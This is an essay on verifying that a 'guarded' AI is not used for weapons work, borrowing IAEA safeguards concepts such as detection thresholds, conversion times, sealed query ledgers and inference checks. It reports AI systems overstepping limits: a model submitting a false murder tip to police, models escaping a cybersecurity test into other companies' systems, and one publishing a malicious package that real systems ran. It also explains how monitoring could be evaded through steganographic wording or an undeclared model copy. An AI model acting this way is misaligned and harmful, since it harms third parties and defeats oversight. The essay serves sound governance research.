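AI companies have set thresholds of their own, which determine when a model needs stronger safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* compares those that its member companies had in May 2025. Anthropic has since revised its version, and the table uses the definitions from its September 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model:

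| Company | Help for people with limited skills | Help for experts or well-resourced teams |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | Meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Significant help with laboratory protocols, giving a substantial increase in the ability to cause mass casualties | None listed |
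| Microsoft (2025) | Significantly lower barriers to developing and delivering a known threat | Meaningful help in developing a highly dangerous new threat |
| Anthropic (2026) | Significant help in making and using weapons that could cause catastrophic damage (CB-1) | The model can replace the scarce human experts needed to develop new weapons (CB-2) |

None of these thresholds contains a number comparable to 8 kg. The companies use words such as "significant" and "meaningful", and the Forum acknowledges that each developer must judge for itself what those words mean.

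Developers also have to decide what to compare the AI with. If they compare it with whatever is freely available at the time, its measured uplift can shrink as free models improve, even though the people using it are becoming more capable. Comparing it with what was available in a fixed year avoids this but becomes less realistic over time. Inspectors of a guarded AI would probably need both figures, the first to estimate what the custodian gained over everybody else and the second to estimate how dangerous the available help had become.

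These thresholds describe what a model could do for somebody, not what it has done, so a custodian could hold a model far above every threshold and never misuse it. In nuclear terms, crossing one is closer to finding that a reactor can produce plutonium than to finding that 8 kg of it is missing.

Anthropic's system card comes closest to providing a scale for the answers themselves. Anthropic asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with Claude Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant it added nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, and a 4 meant it offered rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saved experts meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Of the three chemistry experts, two rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the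 other gave it a 0.

That spread covers most of the scale. A review by MCNAIR criticises Anthropic for relying on what may have been fewer than ten experts. By comparison, the IAEA expects reprocessing plants to measure their plutonium to within about 1%.

### Why novices are a poor guide to an expert custodian

Most uplift trials study outsiders with little training. A custodian who wanted to misuse the AI could employ experienced scientists, equip them well, and give them a version without filters. The large laboratory trial therefore can't show that such a custodian would gain little. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

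A single answer can greatly improve an expert team's chances, even though experts have less to learn than novices and may gain less in relative terms. In the five-hurdle example, a team that is already strong at four hurdles can at most triple its chances, but this takes it from 20% to 59% and requires just one answer. A novice team that receives help with all five hurdles improves its chances 243-fold.

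Experts are also better at using the answers. Anthropic found that people who knew how to challenge Claude Mythos 5.1 caught its mistakes more often, while others carried the errors forward. Its testers found errors of scale and figures that turned out to be guesses. A novice might lose months to a mistake like these, which a specialist would spot in minutes.

The evidence on trained scientists is thinner but suggests larger effects. Anthropic also tested PhD-level biologists in 2026, before releasing Claude Mythos Preview. On hazardous planning tasks, they scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI help and 0.37 with only the internet, though none of the plans was fully workable. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that the version without safeguards, which is the one a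 custodian would have, could significantly help well-resourced groups.

For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also ran a defensive exercise in which five biologists, each working with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. The two teams with expertise in plant diseases scored slightly higher than the other three, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best team without that expertise beat one of the expert teams on every measure. The exercise was tiny and had no comparison group. If the result holds more widely, a custodian might not need to recruit subject specialists, which would remove one of the traditional signs of a weapons programme.

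Nobody has published a randomised laboratory trial with expert teams. METR explains that experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the research is new, and dangerous subjects need closer oversight. Inspectors would therefore have the least evidence about experts, the people they would be inspecting.

### Could "cannot be excluded" apply to answers?

AI companies have used language close to the "cannot be excluded" in the IAEA's definition of an SQ. When Anthropic strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it explained that it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons. According to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind also added safeguards for the same reason.

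To apply the phrase to answers, inspectors would have to specify who was using them. The equivalent of the IAEA's worst case would be a custodian that lacks only the answers and might need just one to complete the project. The SQ would then be one answer, and every research project that used the AI would exceed it.

A fixed reference team would be more workable. Inspectors could assemble groups of capable scientists, give each a standard laboratory and a set of answers the custodian had received, and see how often they completed a harmless stand-in for the weapons task. The possibility of success would count as excluded if the results showed, with 95% confidence, that the teams' chance of success was below an agreed level.

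Ruling out a lower chance of success takes many more trials. If 30 teams try and all of them fail, the true chance of success could still be nearly 10%. To bring that upper limit below 1%, inspectors would need 299 failures in a row. Testing every set of answers this way would be far too expensive, and a handful of trials would rule out only a high chance of success.

So a single figure as authoritative as 8 kg looks out of reach. A rougher rule might work for weapons when specialists understand well how they are developed. Inspectors could track how many of the necessary steps a project's answers covered, and use occasional trials to decide which combinations of steps to weight most heavily. They would examine a project more closely once its answers covered a combination that the trials had not shown to be safe. A possibility that "cannot be excluded" would then trigger an inquiry, as a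 discrepancy in a plant's accounts does, but would not be a finding of misuse.

Somebody would still have to know which combinations were dangerous. A nuclear inspector can weigh plutonium without knowing how to design a bomb, because the agency has condensed the relevant knowledge into a published number. But an inspector of answers would need some of that knowledge for each assessment. The best benchmarks for nuclear weapons are classified and belong to governments that already have the weapons. They can't share the benchmarks with an international inspectorate without spreading the knowledge the inspections are meant to contain, and one of those governments might be the custodian under inspection.

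Such a government could keep its benchmarks on a sealed computer that compared them with the answers and reported only a pass or a fail. But each result could reveal up to one bit about the benchmarks, so it would have to limit the number of tests. Inspectors would have to trust that the government had loaded the right benchmarks. Biology may offer a better starting point, because many of the relevant specialists work in universities and public health and could serve on an international panel. The panel's detailed criteria would still have to stay secret.

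## How soon would misuse have to be detected?

Inspectors of a guarded AI would need a deadline for detecting misuse as well as a threshold for how much misuse matters. The IAEA bases its deadlines on conversion time, the time needed to turn nuclear material into the metal components of a bomb. This ranges from about a week for plutonium metal to as much as a year for low-enriched uranium. The counterpart for an AI is the time a custodian would need to produce a usable weapon after getting the necessary answers.

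Inspectors following the IAEA's method would assume that, in the worst case, the custodian's laboratory already exists, its staff have practised on harmless substitutes, and they have finished every part of the weapon that doesn't depend on the AI's answers. The estimate would end slightly later than in the nuclear case, where it stops at finished metal components, because many other weapons have no such obvious intermediate stage.

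### How far an answer is from use

The IAEA allows more time to detect the diversion of material that needs more work before it can be used in a weapon, and inspectors could sort the AI's answers in the same way. General theory resembles spent fuel, because a custodian that has only the theory must still choose a design, work out how to make it, and then make it. A design choice resembles plutonium oxide, because the custodian knows which of several approaches to pursue but must still develop a method and carry it out. A tested procedure resembles plutonium metal, because the custodian only has to follow the instructions.

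An AI that only answers questions has not tested anything, but its answers could belong in the last group. The system that Bengio and his colleagues propose would estimate the probability that a procedure works. If its past predictions of 98% had come true 98% of the time, a custodian might skip a round of experiments.

Getting plutonium from spent fuel takes a reprocessing plant and weeks of chemical work, but a custodian with a general theory can ask the AI for the design choice next and have it within minutes. Theory is therefore a long way from use only if inspectors also see the follow-up questions. A custodian with an undeclared copy of the AI can ask that copy instead, without inspectors seeing. A cautious inspector would treat the thinking as nearly instant and base the conversion time on the physical work that remains.

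### A budget of days

For a warning to be useful, three periods have to fit within the conversion time:

review interval + investigation time + response time ≤ conversion time

The review interval is the time between inspectors' checks of the AI's use. The full interval has to be counted, because a custodian might obtain the decisive answer just after a check. Investigation time is how long inspectors need to determine whether a suspicious pattern is weapons work or ordinary research. Response time is how long governments then need to stop any weapons work.

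Suppose that inspectors need 30 days to investigate and governments need 60 to respond. With a conversion time of 180 days, 90 days remain, so inspectors could review the AI's use every 90 days. With a conversion time of 14 days, no review interval is short enough. Even if inspectors noticed the decisive answer on the day the custodian received it, the response would be complete 76 days too late. The table applies the same rule to all three kinds of answer, using invented conversion times:

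| Kind of answer | Nuclear counterpart | Conversion time | Longest review interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| General theory | Spent fuel | 540 days | 450 days |
| Design choice | Plutonium oxide | 180 days | 90 days |
| Tested procedure | Plutonium metal | 14 days | None |

The IAEA's own goals would fail this test for plutonium metal, as Cochran's criticism of their timing implies.

One way an agreement could leave more time for detection is to investigate and respond faster. If investigation took three days and response took four, a 14-day conversion time would allow weekly reviews. Some arms-control bodies can already move quickly. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can launch a "challenge inspection" of a suspected violator within 12 hours of giving notice (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*).

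Inspectors could also review the AI's use continuously. AMC Insights (2026) found that international inspectorates have used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect one another directly. It suggests an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring of computers, with site visits as a backup.

Another option is to delay the most sensitive answers. Each day of delay adds a day to the time available to detect misuse. With a 14-day conversion time and continuous review, the custodian would have to wait at least 76 days for an answer. Somebody other than the custodian would have to control its release. A vaccine researcher could not wait 11 weeks during an outbreak, so this would suit only a narrow class of questions.

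Finally, inspectors might recognise a project before the team has all its answers. If the team spends 120 days collecting them and its questions look suspicious by day 40, inspectors gain 80 days. Adding a 14-day conversion time gives them 94 days, just enough time to review the AI's use every four days. Early questions about theory would therefore be valuable to inspectors, even though they are far from a weapon.

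The parties would still have to negotiate the interval. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty that government was willing to accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed on-site inspections.

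### How long weapons have taken

The United States took just under three years from setting up the Manhattan Project in August 1942 to its first nuclear test in July 1945. The Soviet Union took four years from the start of its full-scale effort in August 1945, and China took nearly ten from its decision to build a bomb in January 1955. All three countries spent much of that time building an industry to produce plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Under the IAEA's worst-case assumption, all that work is already done and the remaining steps take 7–10 days.

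Estimates for individual steps vary just as widely. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study that concluded a state could build a small, crude reprocessing plant in four to six months and produce its first 10 kg of plutonium metal about a week after starting it up. A Sandia National Laboratories study estimated that preparation would take six technicians about eight months. The time needed to obtain the plutonium could therefore be a week if the plant already exists, or more than half a year if it doesn't. An inspector who wrongly assumed that a custodian had no laboratory could overestimate the time the custodian needed by a similar amount.

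The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from a weapon. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage writes that nobody yet knows the equivalent time for AI. He thinks it could be hours, minutes or even seconds for some very specific changes, or months for the most dangerous activities. His main example is a company that disables an important safety feature because it slows down automated research. Unlike making most weapons, this requires no physical work.

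Cyberweapons are an exception, since the AI's answer may itself be the weapon. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package during a test that was mistakenly connected to the internet. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Nobody had ordered an attack on those systems, but a custodian who wanted to attack them could presumably have moved just as fast. Inspectors cannot complete an investigation in an hour, so for this kind of misuse they would have to hold the answer back or help the potential victims repair their systems first.

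### Whether AI shortens the time

The clearest evidence that AI speeds up harmful work also comes from computing. In its September report on misuse of its models, Anthropic (2026) measures uplift by speed, scale and depth, and concludes that attackers can now operate faster and with fewer resources throughout a cyberattack. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, AI saved novices about six days on growing cells. Neither result shows how much time AI would save a state weapons programme.

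*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models the related question of whether detection can keep up as AI makes secret nuclear programmes easier. It uses one index for a state's ability to hide a programme, starting at 20, and another for the world's ability to find it, starting at 50. The ability to hide grows smoothly and levels off at 120, because better designs do not remove the need for material and equipment. Detection improves in occasional jumps, since governments have tended to upgrade it after a crisis.

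The gap between the two indices sets the chance of detecting a secret programme. It is close to even when they are equal and never falls below 10%. States begin such programmes at a rate of 5% a year, which Allison and Herzog base partly on the four they count as discovered since 1991. They then compare ordinary improvements in detection with a "moonshot" of three larger upgrades, in years one, three and six:

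| Initial doubling time of the ability to hide | Chance of at least one undetected programme in ten years | The same with a detection "moonshot" |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% |

The moonshot almost eliminates the risk in the slowest case but makes little difference in the fastest. In the model's equations, hiding overtakes detection after about 13 months in the fastest case, and the moonshot delays this by only about four months. For most of the remaining decade, the chance of detection is close to its 10% minimum. If states also start more secret programmes when they expect them to go undetected, the risk in the fastest case rises to 76%, or 59% with the moonshot.

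These percentages depend on starting values that Allison and Herzog chose by judgement, and they present their model as an aid to reasoning, not a forecast. They also assume that better AI makes programmes easier to hide, but don't measure the effect. The model estimates whether anybody notices a programme, not how quickly the programme produces a weapon, so it cannot supply a conversion time.

When the ability to hide is growing quickly, Allison and Herzog find that introducing an improvement in detection two years sooner reduces the risk more than making the improvement twice as large. Rapid change also affects the timing rule. The IAEA's conversion times have not changed since at least 2001, but a figure for AI could be out of date within a year, which would make a review interval based on it too long.

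### What a response could still stop

If inspectors find 8 kg of diverted plutonium, the state can put it back under seal, and the bomb project loses its material. Nobody can take back an answer from the AI in this way, because the custodian's scientists have already read it and may have copied it, and no inspector could confirm that every copy is gone. Daley makes a similar point about an agreement to limit the training of powerful models. He writes that if inspectors detect a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, they provide "information, not a warning".

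A response would therefore have to stop what the team does after it gets the AI's answer. Governments could target the physical work by inspecting the laboratory, blocking deliveries of equipment, or seizing what the team has made. This works best if the weapon needs something scarce or conspicuous. Allison and Herzog note that a state can carry out the final stages of building a nuclear weapon in small laboratories, which are hard to observe, so nuclear monitoring concentrates on the production of the material. If a weapon can be made from ordinary supplies, inspectors might have no comparable stage to monitor.

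The other target is future access. If a project has six of the ten answers it needs, suspending the custodian's use of the AI could stop the project from getting the other four. Once the project has all ten, suspension only prevents the next project. Somebody other than the custodian would need the power to suspend access, and suspension would not stop the use of an undeclared copy.

Inspectors of answers could learn more about a planned misuse than nuclear inspectors can, because a set of questions can reveal what the custodian hopes to exploit, while missing plutonium reveals little about the weapon a state is planning. If the custodian had been looking for a weakness in a widely used cipher, for instance, inspectors could warn the cipher's maintainers, who could begin replacing it. The same approach might work for a disease if there were time to develop a treatment. Replacing a cipher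 across the internet can take years, however, so the response time in the budget has to run until the defence is in place.

### How late AI companies have noticed

No public case shows how quickly inspectors would catch a custodian misusing its own AI. But several recent accidents at Anthropic show how long problems can go unnoticed even when the company wants to find them.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates Anthropic's notice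 to 7 October, 81 days after the submission. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident.

The cybersecurity tests provide a more detailed timeline. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems. Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later. Within another day it had searched 141,006 runs and found three similar incidents, the earliest from April. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed the incidents.

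Finding the incidents took about a day once somebody looked. Almost all of the delay came from the months in which nobody had looked, which the timing rule calls the review interval. That interval should be relatively easy to shorten, because a computer can do most of the reading.

A fast search can still miss incidents. In September Anthropic (2026) reported a fourth incident, which dated from January but was discovered only in August because the first search had missed a set of transcripts. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found no further incidents as serious as the first four.

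The longest gap concerned biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with such weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged. The raw transcripts survived, and when Anthropic searched them afterwards, it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety tests, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse.

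This turned out well, but 11 months is nearly twice the 180-day conversion time in the earlier example. A contractor who obtained a dangerous design choice in the first week could have finished the weapon before anyone knew the filters were off.

On the same platforms, a few contractors used a flaw to get unauthorised access to Anthropic's models. The Next Web reports that this access lasted several weeks and ended within 90 minutes of Anthropic learning about it from an outside tip. A custodian can therefore cut off access very quickly, at least when it wants to.

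### When the legal clock starts

Laws on reporting AI incidents do little to speed up discovery, because their deadlines start only once the developer knows about the incident. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred. In the European Union, a code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, after the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

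All these deadlines run from when the company finds out about an incident, so a company that checked its records only once a year could still meet them. The IAEA's detection time starts at the diversion itself. In the case of the July notices, Anthropic found the three cybersecurity incidents on a Friday and told the organisations it could reach on the following Monday. That would have roughly met a 72-hour deadline, but the warning came about three months after the earliest attack.

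A guilty custodian knows about the misuse from the first day, so its reporting deadline starts at once, but it would have to report itself. An agreement on guarded AI would need to make an independent inspector responsible for meeting a deadline that starts when the AI gives the answer.

### When nobody acts on a warning

Even a prompt warning may achieve nothing if governments ignore it or cannot agree on a response. Wasil, a researcher on AI and national security, raises this objection to proposals for an "IAEA for AI". The IAEA and the OPCW, its counterpart for chemical weapons, inspect and report, but neither can force a state to comply. In 2021 the OPCW suspended Syria's privileges for violating the ban on chemical weapons, but its ally Russia could block stronger measures at the Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine,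 but the OPCW opened no official investigation.

Brundage draws a similar lesson from the attacks on Iran, which he writes went ahead even though hardly anyone doubted the agency's main findings. The United States and Israel apparently still disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which inspectors find much harder to verify than large-scale enrichment. Records of an AI's use might leave the same doubt, since people's questions don't always reveal what they have decided to do.

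Both still see value in inspections. Brundage supports an IAEA for AI but thinks it would not be enough by itself. Wasil values inspectors as a trusted source of facts, and in his account of Iran in the 2000s, detection had some effect. The IAEA's findings led to sanctions, then negotiations and eventually the 2015 deal. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. This substantially weakened the deal but did not end it, because other countries continued to support it.

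A small calculation shows how much depends on the response. Suppose, with invented figures, that a weapon is worth 100 points to a custodian, that the penalty for misuse costs it 60, and that inspectors have an 80% chance of catching it. The custodian's expected gain depends on when they do so and on what governments do next:

| What happens if inspectors catch the custodian | Expected gain from misuse |
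|---|---|
| Too late to stop the weapon, but governments impose the penalty | 100 − 0.8 × 60 = 52 |
| In time to stop the weapon, and governments also impose the penalty | 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 60 = −28 |
| In time, and governments stop the weapon but impose no penalty | 0.2 × 100 = 20 |
| At any time, and governments do nothing | 100 |

With the same penalty and the same chance of being caught, earlier detection can make misuse no longer worth the risk. This is the best argument for timely detection, and it applies even when penalties are too weak to deter misuse by themselves. But early detection makes no difference in the last row, so Wasil and Brundage are right that it cannot replace enforcement. Under the timing rule, a government that never responds has an infinite response time, so no review interval is short enough.

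How likely governments are to act depends on who the custodian is. If the custodian is a company and its government wants the misuse stopped, police and courts can close a laboratory within days. If the custodian is a government, other states have to put pressure on it. The leading AI companies are American, and the United States can veto any Security Council resolution against itself.

Other states might have more influence through the supply of computing power. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which proposes an international halt to the development of superintelligence, argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could deter and detect violators outside the agreement. Brundage also thinks that chip supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones, because one company, TSMC, leads chip manufacturing and another, ASML, is the only maker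 of the most advanced chipmaking machines. But a custodian that already has enough chips to run its AI could finish a weapons project without buying more, and a threat to cut off supply would be least effective against the countries that control it.

Daley recommends a rapid process for challenging suspicious activity, with pre-agreed consequences that escalate in stages from extra inspections to the suspension of access to one another's markets. For a guarded AI, the parties might agree that a custodian who refuses inspectors for 7 days loses access to the most sensitive kinds of answer, and that one who refuses for 30 days loses access to the AI altogether. The parties could then respond faster to a refusal because they would already have agreed what to do.

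## What would inspectors count instead of nuclear material?

A deadline is useful only if inspectors have something to check when it arrives. At nuclear plants, they either measure loose material or count sealed items, and an AI installation has a rough equivalent of each.

In bulk accounting, inspectors would meter the machines' computation and compare it with the amount the custodian's declared answers should have needed. In item accounting, they would rely on a query ledger, which would record every question put to the AI and every answer it gave. The ledger would be tamper-evident, and the custodian could not alter it alone. Custodians would probably prefer bulk accounting, because inspectors would learn far less about their research from a meter than from their questions.

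### Balancing the computation

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes auditing how much computation cloud companies provide to each customer, and gives a formula for the total:

operations = peak speed × share of peak speed in use × seconds × number of chips

In an invented example, an installation has 1,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed. In 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, they perform roughly 1.04 × 10^24 operations. A model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) needs about two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10^11 operations, to process each token. The installation can therefore process about 5.2 trillion tokens in the month. If the tokens in the declared questions and answers add up to that figure, the account balances.

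Now suppose that the metering has an uncertainty of 1%, which is 52 billion tokens. A team seeking help with a weapon might use 10 million tokens, about seven times as many as the heaviest user in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The uncertainty would hide about 5,200 such consultations. If the 1% is a standard deviation, the rule for plutonium plants applies, and the smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is 3.3 times larger:

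| Undeclared use in one month (illustration) | Tokens | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| One weapons consultation | 10 million | 0.0002% |
| One chip running all month | 5.2 billion | 0.1% |
| One standard deviation of the metering | 52 billion | 1% |
| Smallest use detectable with 95% probability | 171 billion | 3.3% |

The whole installation could complete the weapons consultation in five seconds, so inspectors would need to measure the month's computation to within about 0.00006% to detect it reliably.

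Even 1% would be hard to achieve. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to do the accounting. Inspectors could count the hours that chips were active and assume efficient use, estimate the number of operations from the power drawn, or check whether the pattern of power use fits the declared work. But a chip may run at under 1% to about 90% of its peak speed, depending on the task and the software. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, the time of day alone changed the training speed by 1–2%.

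Power patterns could help distinguish different kinds of computing work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200 chip, including recordings of training runs hidden among declared answers to users. A weapons consultation would be harder to pick out because it involves the same kind of computation as any other consultation.

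Metering is better suited to detecting large violations. With 1% uncertainty, inspectors in the example could notice if the custodian used more than about 33 of its 1,000 chips all month for something undeclared, such as training another model. Baker and colleagues consider the use of thousands of chips for several months, and they acknowledge that small deployments could go undetected within the sensors' margin of error. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, likewise warn that energy readings may reveal only large violations.

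Inspectors who want to catch a single consultation therefore have to record each answer. They can't use the meter to prove the record is complete, because a ledger with 5,000 consultations missing would still balance. To show that nothing is missing, they would have to control every route by which an answer can leave the machines.

### Sealing the record

AI companies already keep logs, but *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) calls such logs "self-certifying", because the organisation that produces them also controls the system that could change them.

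The standard remedy uses a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data. Changing one letter of the data gives a completely different fingerprint, and in practice nobody can reconstruct a long text from its hash. If each ledger entry includes the hash of the previous entry, altering an old entry breaks every later link. A custodian could still rebuild the chain from that point, so somebody else must hold a recent hash. An inspectorate that received one every minute could later detect any change to the earlier entries without reading any of the questions.

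*Separating Intelligence from Inference* specifies a certificate for each answer, containing the time, the identity of the device, and hashes of the question, the answer and the model. A security chip signs the certificate with a key that never leaves the chip. The certificate is convincing only if the chip is secure, and Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security chip of this type. A custodian would have far more money than the student and would have the chips in its own building.

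*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) demonstrates a working prototype of a tamper-evident ledger, but leaves field experiments to future research. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no standard format for such logs has yet been widely adopted. Engineers know how to detect changed entries, but missing entries are much harder to detect.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose to catch omissions at the edge of the data centre. Every cable to the outside world would pass through a gateway that hashes all traffic and sends only the hashes to inspectors, while the custodian keeps the data. Inspectors could later pick any hash and require the custodian to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If the custodian failed to submit it, inspectors would know that unexplained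 data had crossed the boundary.

The two sides would not need to trust the same processor. Optical splitters would copy the light in the fibres, so the custodian could confirm that only hashes reached the inspectors, and the inspectors could confirm that nobody had altered the hashes on the way. When the gateway needed a random number, each side would commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway would combine the two so that neither side could choose the result.

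The gateway is only a design so far. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and they want security specialists to attack it before anyone relies on it. They also note that it would not stop a custodian from hiding information in the exact wording of ordinary answers. They estimate that even with checks on the answers, about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token could get through. At the example installation's rate of two million tokens a second, a custodian could in the worst case leak the text of a 10-million-token consultation in about half an hour.

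The boundary must also keep people out. If the custodian's scientists can read answers on a screen inside the building, those answers never pass through the gateway, and inspectors would have to treat every screen as another place where answers can leave.

Storage would be relatively cheap. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the packaging around each token a chatbot sends takes up about 200 bytes, so a month's traffic in the example would fill about a petabyte, or a million gigabytes. At the drive prices Baker and colleagues use, storing it would cost less than $50,000, compared with about $30 million for the chips.

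### Splitting the key

Hashes reveal changes, but inspectors sometimes need to read the contents. A custodian with the only copy can delete it or refuse to hand it over. But if the inspectorate has a readable copy, one spy on its staff could steal years of research. A compromise is to store an encrypted copy and divide the key among several parties.

Cryptographers have known how to split a key among several holders since 1979. In a simple version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Suppose the key is 7 and the line is y = 7 + 3x. The custodian receives the point (1, 10), the inspectorate receives (2, 13), and a court receives (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find the 7. Lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height, so one holder alone learns nothing about the key. Real systems use much larger numbers, and curves instead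 of lines when more than two holders must agree.

Negotiators would have to decide how many of the three holders must agree to an inspection. The custodian could block every inspection if all three must agree. If any two are enough, the inspectorate and the court could read the custodian's research without its consent, so the custodian would care a great deal about who appoints the judges.

The parties also need a safe place to decrypt the records. Baker and colleagues suggest a small computer cluster that both sides guard. The custodian would control what information leaves it, and the inspectors would supply and operate the machines. Such clusters still have to be built. An alternative is Confidential Computing, in which a chip decrypts data only for a program that all the parties have approved. The UK AI Security Institute has already used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit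 OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. But Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in this and related security technology from itself and its rival AMD, so a well-funded custodian might defeat the current chips.

### Checking that the declared model gave the answer

A sealed ledger can still contain false entries. For example, the custodian might ask the AI about a weapon and record a harmless conversation instead. Inspectors can test an entry by asking the declared model the recorded question again and comparing the answers.

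The answers may differ slightly even when the custodian is honest, because computers round their results and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. Suppose a chip rounds every result to two decimal places and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. It gets 1.00 if it adds them from left to right, but 1.01 if it adds the two small numbers first. AI chips change the order depending on how many requests they are handling at once. A dishonest custodian could therefore blame rounding for a discrepancy it had caused itself.

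One solution is to measure how much variation is normal. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) rerun a model with the same random seed, the number that determines its random choices, and compare the resulting tokens with the recorded ones. Within 300 tokens, their method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a compressed version of itself. They released a free tool that works with widely used software for running models.

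Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, removes the variation instead. Cankaya reproduced a model's calculations exactly by using the same type of chip, software and number of simultaneous requests. Only a few routines for compressed models gave unpredictable results. A custodian that logged these details could no longer blame mismatches on rounding, and each check would become pass or fail. This should also leave less room to hide information in the wording of answers. Cankaya also reproduced the output of several Nvidia chips on ordinary processors, including a complete calculation by a small, 4-billion-parameter model.

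Other researchers want the provider to supply proof. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describe systems in which the provider commits to a record of the model's intermediate calculations and a checker then tests selected parts of it. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditor sends questions that look like any other user's, then demands proof that the promised model answered them.

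These methods suit a customer who suspects a company of secretly substituting a cheaper model. The custodian of a guarded AI would be both the company and the customer, so neither would have a reason to complain. An auditor who poses as a user can confirm that the AI treats the auditor honestly, but learns nothing about unrecorded questions from the custodian's own staff. Checks on the model therefore have to work together with the gateway.

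### How many entries to check

Inspectors could not rerun every entry at a busy installation, so they would choose entries at random. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of catching a custodian that misreports 0.1% of its records, however many records there are. But the weapons consultation in the example is 0.0002% of the month's traffic, so the same number of challenges would probably miss it.

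If each entry holds 1,000 tokens, the month's ledger has 5.2 billion entries, and the consultation takes up 10,000 of them. Inspectors who want a 90% chance of finding at least one of those 10,000 false entries must rerun about 1.2 million entries, according to the formula the IAEA uses for cans of plutonium. A single chip of the kind in the example could do this in about a week. Inspectors would need their own AI chips, however, because imitating such chips in software costs about 10,000 times as much, according to one specialist who spoke to Baker and colleagues.

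The inspectors' task becomes much harder if the custodian has to falsify only a few entries. With ten false entries, inspectors would have to rerun about a fifth of the ledger for the same 90% chance of finding at least one. But a guarded AI might have few users. If it gave only 100,000 answers a month, inspectors could rerun them all.

A custodian that asked the AI questions about weapons and recorded them truthfully would pass all these tests, so inspectors would still have to judge what the questions were for.

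### A copy outside the building

The gravest gap in the scheme is the undeclared copy, because its answers would never enter the ledger.

A copy of the model is also easier to hide than a secret enrichment plant, and copying creates no shortage for inspectors to find. A one-terabyte model fits on a single $90 drive. Eight of the chips in the example could run a 10-million-token consultation in about ten minutes.

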